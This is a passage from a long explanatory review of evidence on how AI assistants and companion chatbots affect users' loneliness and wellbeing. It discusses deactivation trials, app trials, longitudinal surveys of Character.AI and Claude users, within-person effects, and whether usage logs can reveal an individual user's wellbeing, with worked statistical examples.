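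A team that can't build every version can test only some of them. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a trial with five components that runs 16 of the 32 possible versions, and *Application of the multiphase optimization strategy to a pilot study* describes one with eight components that runs 16 of 256. Running fewer versions makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

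For example, suppose the makers test warmth, memory and voice with only four of the eight versions: warmth alone, memory alone, voice alone, and all three together. In these four versions, voice is on exactly when warmth and memory are both on or both off. If warmth and memory work badly together, the harm will look like an effect of voice. Designers of these trials try to choose versions so that each effect they care about is mixed up only with one they expect to be tiny, such as an interaction among four components. This is reasonable if those effects really are tiny. Testing fewer versions saves staff a lot of work in a clinic, but much less in software, where a version is often just a combination of switches. It doesn't reduce the number of participants needed to detect an effect of a given size.

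A factorial design can't isolate the effect of a feature that researchers can't change separately from others. When a company trains a new model, the tone, the readiness to disagree and the length of answers may all change together. The steering vector came close to changing warmth alone, but it also increased sycophancy. A later trial could separate the two by crossing warm and cool tones with sycophantic and neutral answers, if the researchers can build an assistant that is warm and still tells people when they are wrong.

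A company can also test the whole update by keeping a random group of users on the old model for a few months. If wellbeing falls, this won't show which change was responsible, but the company can still withdraw the update.

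## Evidence from stopping AI use and from following users over time

A company can keep some users on an old model, but outside researchers can rarely change a commercial assistant's features. They can instead pay people to stop using it, offer them a new app, or survey the same users several months apart.

Randomly assigning people to stop using an app, or to get it, lets researchers measure the effect of the whole product. A survey of people who chose how much to use it can show only that use and wellbeing are associated, not why. Neither result identifies the feature responsible. If users of the warmer assistant became less lonely when they stopped using it, its warmth might not be the cause, because users of the old version might have gained just as much from stopping.

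The effect of a whole product also depends on what people do instead. Someone who gives up a chatbot might phone a friend, search the web or watch television, and a trial measures the average effect of those swaps.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Economists had already used this approach on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent more time with friends and family, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 SD. In a larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott and others compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for only one. The longer break improved emotional state by about 0.06 SD for Facebook users and 0.04 SD for Instagram users.

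These effects are small for products that many people blamed for widespread unhappiness. If AI assistants have effects of a similar size, a trial would need thousands of people to measure them well. The Facebook experiments also don't show whether the news feed, the notifications or something else caused the harm.

### Two weeks without AI

Dora Zhao and colleagues applied the method to AI in a trial that ran from May to July 2026, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from other devices.

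Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more support from other people (by 0.10 SD) and more frequent in-person interactions (by 0.18 SD). Time spent working did not differ detectably. The researchers surveyed participants again after two more weeks, during which everyone was free to use AI.

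| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | −0.16 SD |
| Competence | No detectable difference | +0.18 SD |
| Autonomy | No detectable difference | +0.18 SD |
| Emotional state | No detectable difference | +0.08 SD, could be chance |
| General wellbeing | No detectable difference | +0.07 SD, could be chance |

The loneliness estimate is not very precise. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero.

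The trial is too small to show that giving up AI affects loneliness but not the rest of wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 SD. At the follow-up, the interval for general wellbeing ran from roughly −0.06 to +0.19 SD, which includes a benefit as large as the one for loneliness. The two dimensions may respond differently, or the difference between the two results may be due to chance.

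The estimated benefit of stopping also grew at follow-up, when it should have faded if AI was making people lonely, since they could use it again. This could be chance, since the interval at follow-up (about −0.30 to −0.03 SD) covers nearly all of the earlier one. Or people may not have gone back to their old habits. The 14-day group still reported using AI less than the one-day group did. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too noisy to be significant.

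The gains in competence and autonomy appeared only at the follow-up. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take longer to develop. People who had managed two weeks without AI, and earned a bonus for it, may also have been pleased with themselves. That would lead them to rate themselves as more capable and in control, regardless of how using AI had affected them before.

### The comparison group, the money and the missing answers

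The researchers asked the comparison group to give up AI for one day so that both groups would have to install the extension and agree to go without AI in return for payment. If simply signing up for such a study tends to make people feel better, it should do so in both groups. The researchers also hoped that a one-day task would keep the comparison group from losing interest and dropping out.

It worked only partly. Everyone knew how long they had to abstain, and someone who has gone two weeks without AI has much more reason to think it must have changed them than someone who has gone one day. The bonus for complying was also much larger for the 14 days ($80) than for the single day ($5.71).

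All the social outcomes are self-reports, so participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But people trying to please the researchers, or cheered up by $80, would probably have reported better moods as well, and the trial detected no improvement in mood. In the daily surveys, the gap in how many people participants interacted with also widened over the two weeks, whereas a wish to please would more likely have affected answers from the start. Still, the researchers did not check the self-reports with participants' friends.

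The payment also affects who the results apply to. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes people who would want much more because their job depends on it or because it is the only thing they talk to in the evening. These people might gain more from stopping than participants did, or be harmed by it.

Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, is a more measurable problem. At the end of the two weeks, 85.9% of the 14-day group answered the survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. If the one-day group had been equally complete, the extra people would have made up about 14% of it:

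(85.9 − 74.3) ÷ 85.9 ≈ 0.135

For their absence to explain the whole effect, their loneliness would have to have improved by much more than that of the people who stayed:

0.10 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.74 SD

That seems unlikely. But if they had improved by only 0.2 SD more, the effect would shrink from 0.10 to about 0.07 SD and would no longer be statistically significant. The researchers got similar estimates when they reweighted the answers to account for the uneven dropout. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting corrects only for differences that the researchers measured.

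Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% had fully complied. The researchers rightly counted everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they complied, which probably makes the estimated effect a little too small. If those who didn't fully comply gained nothing, the effect on those who did would be about 0.12 SD (0.10 ÷ 0.81).

A research grant from OpenAI covered participants' compensation, though the result was not favourable to the company. Zhao and colleagues had decided to study ChatGPT before they received the grant, and they report that OpenAI had no part in the design or the analysis.

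### How a useful tool could make people lonelier

Zhao and colleagues explain their result by displacement, which happens when one activity takes the place of another. AI most obviously displaces time with friends, since people can spend that time with a chatbot instead. It can also displace help from other people. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of asking their mother loses the conversation that would have come with it.

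The trial fits the second version somewhat better. If lost hours were the problem, people who had been using AI for longer each day should have gained most from stopping, but the researchers found no sign of this. People who had held an account for longer did gain more. That could mean that people gradually come to use AI for small errands that used to involve other people, although early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

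When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, about 42% of answers described an improvement and about the same share described little or no change. In 7.7% of answers, people mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for something they would otherwise have got from AI. In another 9.2%, they mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

The researchers also found that people who socialised more in the first week, or were more satisfied with their social lives that week, were less lonely at the end. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people socialised, and someone whose loneliness was already easing may have been more willing to accept an invitation.

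If displaced help is the explanation, the cause could be that the assistant gives good answers at any hour and users don't feel they are imposing on anyone. In that case, no single feature may be at fault. A company can't remove these qualities without ruining the product, which may be why Zhao and colleagues instead recommend adding active support for contact between people. Their trial did not test any such addition.

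### An app that reduced loneliness

An AI product can also make people less lonely. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three US colleges and universities in autumn 2024. The app asks users how they feel, chats with them through a character called Sunnie, and then suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or walking in nature. At the time, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

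Half the students, chosen at random, got the app for six weeks and were told to use it at least twice a week. The others were on a waiting list and carried on as before. By the end, the app group had improved more than the waiting-list group on positive feelings, loneliness, belonging and resilience. Mindfulness and flourishing stayed level in the app group but declined in the waiting-list group.

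Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on, probably because students were making friends. Without the waiting list for comparison, a survey of app users would have overstated the app's effect on loneliness. It would also have understated the effect on flourishing, which did not change among app users.

The effects were small. On positive feelings, the app group ended 1.09 points ahead, which was 0.33 SD, but part of that gap seems to have been there from the start. The gap grew by 0.22 points between one survey and the next, over three intervals:

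0.22 × 3 = 0.66 points

0.66 ÷ 1.09 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20 SD

The trial detected no effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability. Cachia and colleagues suggest this is because the students were not patients and used the app only lightly.

Six of the eight main wellbeing outcomes differed significantly between the groups, but all six p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05. None would pass a strict correction for testing eight outcomes, which would require a p-value below about 0.006 (0.05 ÷ 8). Still, six significant results out of eight is more than chance would usually produce, even allowing for the correlation between the outcomes.

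Dropout was similar in the two groups, a clear advantage over the deactivation trial. But the comparison was less careful, because students on the waiting list did nothing new. Some of the benefit may have come from expecting to feel better, or from reflecting for two minutes a few times a week, and a paper diary might have helped as much. The trial tested the chatbot, the activities, the badges and the weekly summaries together, so it can't show which of them helped. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

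Students became less lonely when they were given Flourish, and ChatGPT users became less lonely when they stopped using AI. Flourish repeatedly prompts users to talk to someone, while ChatGPT often makes that unnecessary. The amount of contact with other people that each product led to could therefore explain both results, but neither trial varied that contact directly.

### What surveys of screen time taught

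Following users without intervening is cheaper than running a trial and can go on for longer. But the method has produced conflicting results in research on social media and smartphones. Some researchers found alarming links between use and teenagers' unhappiness, while others, sometimes using the same data, found almost none.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski showed how this could happen in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). They used three large surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents. Each survey allowed many reasonable choices about which questions to count as wellbeing, which to count as technology use and what else to adjust for, so they ran thousands of combinations. The typical link was negative but tiny. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (√0.004).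 The link between regularly eating potatoes and wellbeing was nearly as negative.

Researchers who study AI use have the same freedom. With four dimensions of wellbeing and five measures of use, they have 20 possible links to test, and they also choose which variables to adjust for.

### Character.AI users a year later

Reverse causation is a harder problem than the choice of analysis. As with social media, heavy users of companion chatbots may be unhappy because of the chatbots, or may turn to them because they are unhappy, and a single survey can't show which. Surveying the same people twice can help, because wellbeing at the second survey can't have caused use at the first.

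In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personalities. They reached 439 of these users again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. They also asked six questions about wellbeing, including one on loneliness and one on life satisfaction.

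In the paper, use at the first survey had no detectable link with later wellbeing after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the first survey and use at the second. For intensity, the estimate was −0.03 SD, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.06. The subtitle's claim that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being" suggests that lower wellbeing followed earlier use, but these results don't clearly show that order.

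The link they did find has two steps. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so a year later (0.42), and people who used them intensively a year later had lower wellbeing at that time (−0.08). Multiplying the two gives the indirect association that the paper emphasises:

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

The second step uses answers from a single survey, so it again can't show the order of events. If someone's partner left them in month ten, they might be both unhappier and more attached to a chatbot by month twelve, and the calculation would give the same result.

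Adjusting for later use may be too strict a test for Zhang and colleagues, because continued use is one way early use could do harm. Adding the direct and indirect parts gives an overall link of about −0.06 SD between earlier intensity and later wellbeing. With only 439 people, a link that small is hard to tell from zero.

The researchers also estimated people's use at points between the two surveys by taking weighted averages of the two measurements. The link with wellbeing was always negative, but it weakened as the earlier measurement was given more weight. Recent use may matter more than use a year earlier, but the same pattern would appear if low wellbeing were driving people to chatbots.

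Zhang and colleagues also found signs of displacement. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). But the researchers asked about time in person only at the second survey, so these results don't show which came first. People who are stuck at home, perhaps because they have moved to a new town, have fewer people to see and more time to use a chatbot.

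The study also shows how attrition can distort a comparison of averages. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 at the first survey and 4.41 at the second, and average sense of belonging fell from 4.50 to 3.82. The first averages include everyone, but the second include only the 37% who came back. People with lower wellbeing were more likely to come back, which would lower the averages even if nobody's wellbeing had changed. The lower averages therefore don't by themselves show that a year of Character.AI is bad for people.

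The researchers couldn't contact most of the missing people, because almost 60% of the original sample had left Prolific, the website used for recruitment. Of the roughly 478 who remained, 92% took part again. That is more reassuring than the overall rate of 37%, but it doesn't remove the bias, since people who do paid surveys year after year may be those who haven't found anything better. The main analyses compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones and include a statistical correction for who returned. Like the reweighting in the deactivation trial, that correction can't remove every source of bias.

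### Claude users from March to September

For *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on 2 December 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of their use. Outside researchers usually have to rely on users' guesses about how long they spend with a chatbot.

The study covers four dimensions. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), describes them as follows:

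- life satisfaction: how well people think their lives are going
- capability: how confident people are in their own skills
- self-knowledge: how well they understand their own thoughts and decisions
- relationships: how close they feel to other people

The framework is self-determination theory, so capability corresponds roughly to competence and relationships to relatedness. In March, just under 70% of users reported that life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*).

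Among the 624 people who answered twice, life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships had barely changed by September, while capability had fallen from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The fall was statistically significant but small, equivalent to one person in eleven answering a full point lower. If the tests of the four dimensions were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold about 19% of the time even with no real change (1 − 0.95⁴).

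The largest drop was on a statement about building new skills and knowledge. Scores fell most among users aged 18 to 24, by 0.27 points, about three times the average drop. 凤凰网 gives this figure for the skills statement alone, while another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), gives it for capability as a whole.

The timing of the surveys could explain the change for reasons unrelated to AI. In March, most students are in the middle of their courses. In September, many have just come back from a long summer, and others have graduated and are looking for work. Both groups might be less likely to agree that they are building new skills. AI systems also improved between the two surveys, and a young programmer might feel less capable just from reading about them.

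A group of people who didn't use AI, surveyed in the same two months, could have shown whether the dip was seasonal. But everyone in Anthropic's study used Claude, and the comparison with the general public covers only how satisfied users were in March, not how their satisfaction changed. Another survey next March would also help, because a seasonal dip should reverse.

In Anthropic's interviews with AI users, a quarter of those aged 18 to 24 said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. The skills they most often mentioned included writing code line by line and thinking independently. But 80% of the people interviewed about skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one.

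The fall in capability was not linked to how much people used Claude, and users whose use increased over the six months even felt slightly more capable. These results don't rule out harm from AI, although 凤凰网 concludes from them that AI should not take the blame. Participants were paying, active users, so if regular use of any amount weakens people's confidence, light and heavy users in the study would have lost about the same amount. People may also use Claude more because they have started a demanding new project, and the project makes them feel capable. Reverse causation or a shared cause like this could hide a harm as easily as it could create the appearance of one.

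### Deliberate use

Anthropic's main finding is that wellbeing was more closely linked to how people used AI than to how much they used it. According to 虎嗅网, the researchers scored each user on deliberate use, which reflects whether people use AI on purpose and feel in control of it. More than a third of users said they sometimes used it out of habit rather than need.

People with higher scores did better on all four dimensions. The strongest correlation was with self-knowledge, at 0.36, so the two scores share about 13% of their variation (0.36²). Minutes of use, active days and the number of conversations had no clear link with wellbeing.

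This result is plausible and suits a company that sells AI use, but it doesn't show that using AI more deliberately would make anyone better off. Both scores are self-reported, and people who believe they understand their own decisions will naturally also believe that they decide when to use AI, so the two sets of questions may partly measure the same trait. Wellbeing could also lead to deliberate use, since people control their habits more easily when they are sleeping well and not worried about money. Older users scored higher on deliberate use, so age may also explain some of the link.

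Anthropic could test the idea by asking a random half of users to write down what they want from a conversation before starting it. If their wellbeing improved over the following months, deliberate use would be part of the cause.

### Agreement and disagreement between the studies

The results line up differently for each dimension.

| Study | Loneliness and relationships | Feeling capable | Broader wellbeing |
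|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Less lonely without AI | More competent without AI, but only at follow-up | No detectable difference |
| Cachia and colleagues | Less lonely with the app | No detectable change in academic confidence | Flourishing held steady while the waiting list's fell |
| Zhang and colleagues | Heavier use went with less time in person | Not measured | Lower among people using chatbots more at the same time |
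| Anthropic | No clear change in six months | Slight fall, not linked to amount of use | No clear change in life satisfaction |

Anthropic's steady relationship scores don't rule out displacement. Many of its participants had probably been using AI for a long time by March. If they had stopped asking colleagues for help two years earlier, the harm to their relationships may already have happened by March, so their scores could stay steady through September. Surveys that start with established users can detect only new harm. Having people stop using AI can reveal what they lost before the study began, if two weeks is long enough to get it back. According to 虎嗅网, 7% of people in Anthropic's study described turning to AI instead of asking someone for help, so some displacement seems to be happening.

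The findings on amount of use differ partly because the studies measured use differently. Anthropic counted minutes, days and conversations. Only one of the seven questions on Zhang and colleagues' intensity scale is about time. Others are about whether people feel out of touch when they haven't talked to a chatbot for a while, or would be sorry if it disappeared. These questions measure attachment, and unhappy people may well be more attached to a chatbot without spending longer on it. The products also differ, since most people don't use Claude as a romantic partner.

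The evidence on whether AI use makes people feel more or less capable is weak in both directions. People felt more competent after two weeks without AI, which suggests that assistants undermine their sense of competence, but they could also have been proud of having held out. Anthropic's users felt slightly more capable if they used Claude more, though a demanding new project could have caused both.

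The deactivation trial is the best of this evidence on whether everyday AI use makes people lonelier, because it randomly assigned who stopped. The Character.AI study adds less support than it might seem to, because the two studies share four authors and its displacement result doesn't establish which came first. Nobody else has yet repeated the deactivation trial, and it needs repeating because the plausible range for its effect nearly reaches zero.

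A more direct test of displacement would let people keep using AI but change one feature of it. When a user asked for a recipe or an opinion on a difficult email, the assistant could answer as usual and, for a random half of users, also suggest someone they might ask. If that half became less lonely than the other half, designers could keep the feature, whereas a study of two weeks without AI doesn't test a feature they could adopt.

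## Judging one user's wellbeing from usage data

A trial can show how a suggestion affects users on average, but a deployed assistant has to respond to one user at a time. Suppose Ruth usually talks to her companion chatbot for half an hour in the evening, but this week she has talked to it for an hour and a half every night. The chatbot could carry on as normal, ask how she is, or suggest that she call a friend. The best response depends on whether she is lonely, absorbed in a new project or ill in bed, which the chatbot has to judge from only her messages and usage log.

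The AI system's makers might start from what they know about heavy users in general, but even if that knowledge is accurate, it may not apply to Ruth.

### A pattern across people can reverse within each person

Suppose three users rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 every day, and each spends less time with the assistant on half the days and more on the other half.

| User | Shorter days | Longer days | Average |
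|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 minutes, loneliness 2.5 | 30 minutes, loneliness 1.5 | 20 minutes, loneliness 2 |
| Ben | 50 minutes, loneliness 4.5 | 70 minutes, loneliness 3.5 | 60 minutes, loneliness 4 |
| Chloe | 90 minutes, loneliness 6.5 | 110 minutes, loneliness 5.5 | 100 minutes, loneliness 6 |

Comparing the users' averages gives the between-person pattern, in which heavier users are lonelier:

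(6 − 2) ÷ (100 − 20) = +0.05 points per minute

Comparing Ana's longer days with her shorter ones gives a within-person pattern, which has the opposite sign:

(1.5 − 2.5) ÷ (30 − 10) = −0.05 points per minute

Ben and Chloe have the same within-person pattern as Ana. If the company pooled all the days without separating them by person, it would get about +0.04 and might decide to limit everyone's use. Ben would then have only days of shorter use, which are his lonelier ones.

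The within-person pattern doesn't prove that chatting helps Ben either. He may talk to the assistant longer on his days off, when he also sees his sister. Or the assistant could ease his loneliness each evening but gradually replace his friends over a year, in which case both patterns would reflect real effects.

Real data rarely reverse this neatly, but the pattern between people does differ from the pattern within one person over time. Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, had 479 Dutch adolescents keep a diary of their social media use and wellbeing for 100 days. Those who used social media more than their peers felt about as close to their friends as the others did (a correlation of −0.01). But adolescents felt slightly less close to their friends on days when they used it more than usual (−0.05).

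### Who is helped and who is harmed

How a person's wellbeing changes with their usage may also differ between people. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues asked 63 adolescents six times a day for a week how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. After passive use, such as looking at posts without replying, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and 44% felt about the same. The estimated effects ranged from −0.24 to 0.68, on a scale similar to a correlation.

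Members of the same research group found quite different shares in later studies. Van der Wal and colleagues report the result of a three-week study alongside their own result.

| Length of study | Worse | Little or no effect | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Three weeks | 28% | Nearly half | 26% |
| 100 days | 64% | 24% | 11% |

The shares are hard to compare because the studies asked different questions and used different ranges for negligible effects. In the one-week study, adolescents reported their happiness at that moment, while in the 100-day study they rated the whole day each evening. The researchers counted effects between −0.10 and 0.10 as negligible in the first study, but only those between −0.05 and 0.05 in the last.

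The link between social media use and happiness also varies by platform. In the 100-day study, more time on TikTok was linked on average to lower happiness and more time on Snapchat to slightly higher happiness, while time on WhatsApp had no clear link. The same platform can affect different dimensions of one person's wellbeing in different ways. For about one adolescent in seven, social media use was positively linked to at least one of happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and negatively linked to another.

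In *Person Specific Media Effects*, Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues report that the effect of media use on wellbeing ranged from −0.30 to 0.35 between people, and that only a small minority had an effect that matched the average. If that is right, a chatbot that assumed the average effect for a user would usually be wrong about that user.

### How much of the difference is chance

Those percentages treat each person's estimated effect as if it were exact. Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, reanalysed the one-week study and calculated how uncertain each estimate was. They ignored effects smaller than 0.14 points on the seven-point happiness scale, roughly the smallest change people notice. Only one of the 63 adolescents had an effect clearly larger than that. For the other 62, the data could not show whether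 social media helped them, harmed them or did nothing.

The 100-day study has more data on each person, but its average effect is small, at −0.08. Participants completed about 92 diaries each, so the standard error of one person's correlation is roughly:

1 ÷ √92 ≈ 0.10

Suppose social media had the same true effect of −0.08 on every adolescent, and researchers estimated each person's effect separately. If each estimate had a standard error of about 0.1, twice the 0.05 cut-off for a meaningful effect, chance alone would make about 61% of the adolescents look harmed, 28% unaffected and 11% helped. That is very close to the split that van der Wal and colleagues published. Their model pools information across people, which removes much of the noise, so this doesn't prove that social media affected everyone equally. But a split like theirs is weak evidence of real differences unless researchers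 also report the uncertainty.

*Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis* makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which five moods or symptoms are all linked to one another, making ten links, and everyone has the same ten. With about 50 measurements per person, a researcher might have a 50% chance of detecting each link. When comparing two people, the researcher would on average find only a quarter of the links in both (0.5 × 0.5), and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding the same set of links in each. With a 90% chance of detecting each link, the share found in both rises to about 80%, but that requires far more measurements.

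Measuring personal effects twice is another way to check whether they are real. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, followed 297 adolescents for two three-week periods six months apart. Adolescents who were happier than their peers in the first period tended to be happier in the second (a correlation of 0.73), but the estimated effects of social media on their happiness hardly carried over (0.11). About half of the adolescents moved between the harmed, unaffected and helped groups, and only 3% were in the harmed group both times.

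A COVID-19 lockdown fell between the two periods, and the researchers changed how they asked about social media use, so the true effects may be more stable than they appeared. Still, Pouwels and colleagues warn against tailoring help to a person based on a single three-week study. The same caution applies to the trial of warmer and colder models, where researchers sorted people into dependency profiles by their individual trends over four weeks.

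### Borrowing information from other users

A company can get better estimates for one person by combining that person's data with everyone else's, which statisticians call partial pooling. The less data it has on the person, the more weight it gives to the average:

estimate = w × the person's own result + (1 − w) × the average

The weight w is the share of the variation in people's results that reflects real differences between them. Suppose the true effect of a long evening with the chatbot on the next day's mood varies between users with an SD of 0.4 points, and the error in one user's result after two weeks has an SD of 0.8. Then:

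w = 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.2

If Ruth's own data suggest that long evenings lower her mood by 1 point, while they raise the average user's by 0.1, the pooled estimate for her is:

0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.12

The true effect on her could plausibly be from −0.8 to +0.6, so the system's makers should not act on the estimate yet. After eight weeks, the error would halve to 0.4 and w would rise to 0.5. The same result from her own data would then give an estimate of −0.45, but the plausible range would still run from −1.0 to just above zero.

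Pooling stops a company from overreacting to two unusual weeks. But if Ruth is one of the few users whom long evenings harm, pooling makes the harm look milder than it is until the company has collected a lot of data about her.

Pooling can also mislead a company that counts how many users a product harms. Beyens and colleagues used it in the one-week study, which pulled the adolescents' estimates towards the average. In the reanalysis, those estimates had an SD of 0.27, while the model put the SD of the true effects at 0.42. Using the larger figure, Vuorre and colleagues estimated that passive use makes 23% of adolescents in general feel worse, 24% about the same and 53% better, although the share who feel worse could plausibly be from 8% to 39%. The same data therefore suggest that the share who feel worse is higher than the 10% first reported, but they can't show which adolescents are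 affected.

All of this requires people to rate their mood repeatedly, which most users of an assistant won't do. A company that wants to track every user's wellbeing has to estimate it from what users type and when.

### What conversations and logs reveal

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt so far to judge users' wellbeing from usage data. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used a language model to look for 25 kinds of emotional content. Five broad classifiers checked whether a conversation suggested loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If any was positive, the system ran narrower checks, such as whether the user had sought support or the assistant had called them "honey".

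One study ran classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most set off a typical classifier in less than 1% of their conversations, while a few did so in more than half.

The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies, but they could compare only about 400 with the classifier results because the comparison required people who spoke to ChatGPT mostly in English. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect attachment, but the survey mostly asked what people thought of ChatGPT, not how their lives were going. In the accompanying four-week trial, people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations, so emotional content may reveal existing loneliness without showing that the chatbot caused it.

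In the trial, the system flagged an entire conversation if any message set off a classifier, which makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. Some users' conversations became more emotional over three months, but the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in the users' lives had caused this.

Usage signals can also reflect which users choose a feature. Most classifiers triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the trial assigned voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want emotional conversations probably choose voice more often.

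In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations can identify people who are struggling. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who also answered eight standard questions about depression symptoms. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms talked about mental health more (5.7% of conversations versus 3.1%) and used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% versus 9.7%).

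These differences helped very little in picking out individuals. Given one person from each group, the best model would give the person with more symptoms the higher score 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged about 95 of the 195 people with moderate or worse symptoms, along with about 184 of the other 571:

95 ÷ (95 + 184) ≈ 34%

Flagging people at random would have been right about 25% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak to justify silently screening people's private histories. But the model relied on how often people used certain kinds of words, and a current language model that read the conversations might do better.

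A more capable model still can't find information that people never wrote down. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts, and asked the models to predict each adolescent's answers to eight questionnaires. There were about 2.4 million messages, an average of 30,000 per person.

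The models did better on experiences that show up in messages, such as discrimination or being treated badly by peers, and worse on whether the adolescents felt supported. A kind message from a friend is evidence that the friend offered support, but the adolescent may not have felt supported, and the models often missed this. Their scores could also be close to the truth without being useful. If everyone's answer lies between 2 and 4, a model that always predicts 3 is never off by more than a point, but its predictions can't be used to identify who needs help.

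Simple counts of use are even weaker evidence. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. Active days, sessions and minutes each explained between 0.6% and 2.2% of the variation in outcomes such as life satisfaction and sleep, after adjustment for users' starting scores. The number of messages users sent did not predict any of the outcomes. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, which would presumably have preferred a stronger link.

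### Why behaviour and self-reports disagree

Laboratory studies have found similarly weak links between self-reports and behaviour. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) cites average correlations of 0 to 0.20 between questionnaires and behavioural tests of the same trait, such as self-control, empathy or creativity.

One reason is that many behavioural tests have low reliability. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the letters in a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount. That makes the task good for showing that the effect exists but bad for telling people apart. Low reliability then limits how strongly the test can correlate with anything else, as it did for the engagement scale in PERMA. If two measures truly correlate at 0.5, but the questionnaire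 has a reliability of 0.7 and the test only 0.3, researchers will observe:

0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23

The other reason is that a test measures what someone does in one unusual situation, often when they are trying their hardest, while questionnaire answers describe how they usually behave.

For usage logs, the second reason probably matters more. A company can record minutes of use almost perfectly, and users differ enormously in how long they spend, but even an accurate count of Ruth's minutes doesn't measure her loneliness.

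Dang and colleagues think unreliable behavioural measures may still help track short-term changes within one person. In one study they describe, people's momentary performance on a self-control task predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, although people who did better overall didn't snack less. The system's makers may therefore learn more from an unusual week in Ruth's usage than from comparing her with other users, though snacking is a much simpler outcome than loneliness.

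### When a fast signal can replace a slow outcome

A company may want to know within days whether a feature is good for people, when its effect on their friendships could take a year to appear. Medical researchers have the same problem, and sometimes use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later result. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. For an assistant, a signal in the logs could stand in for wellbeing if it met these conditions:

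- It predicts wellbeing in new users, as well as in those whose data the company used to find the link.
- Features that change the signal also change wellbeing, in the same direction and by a predictable amount.
- The features have no large effect on wellbeing that the signal misses, such as replacing time with friends.
- The link survives once the company starts to optimise the signal.

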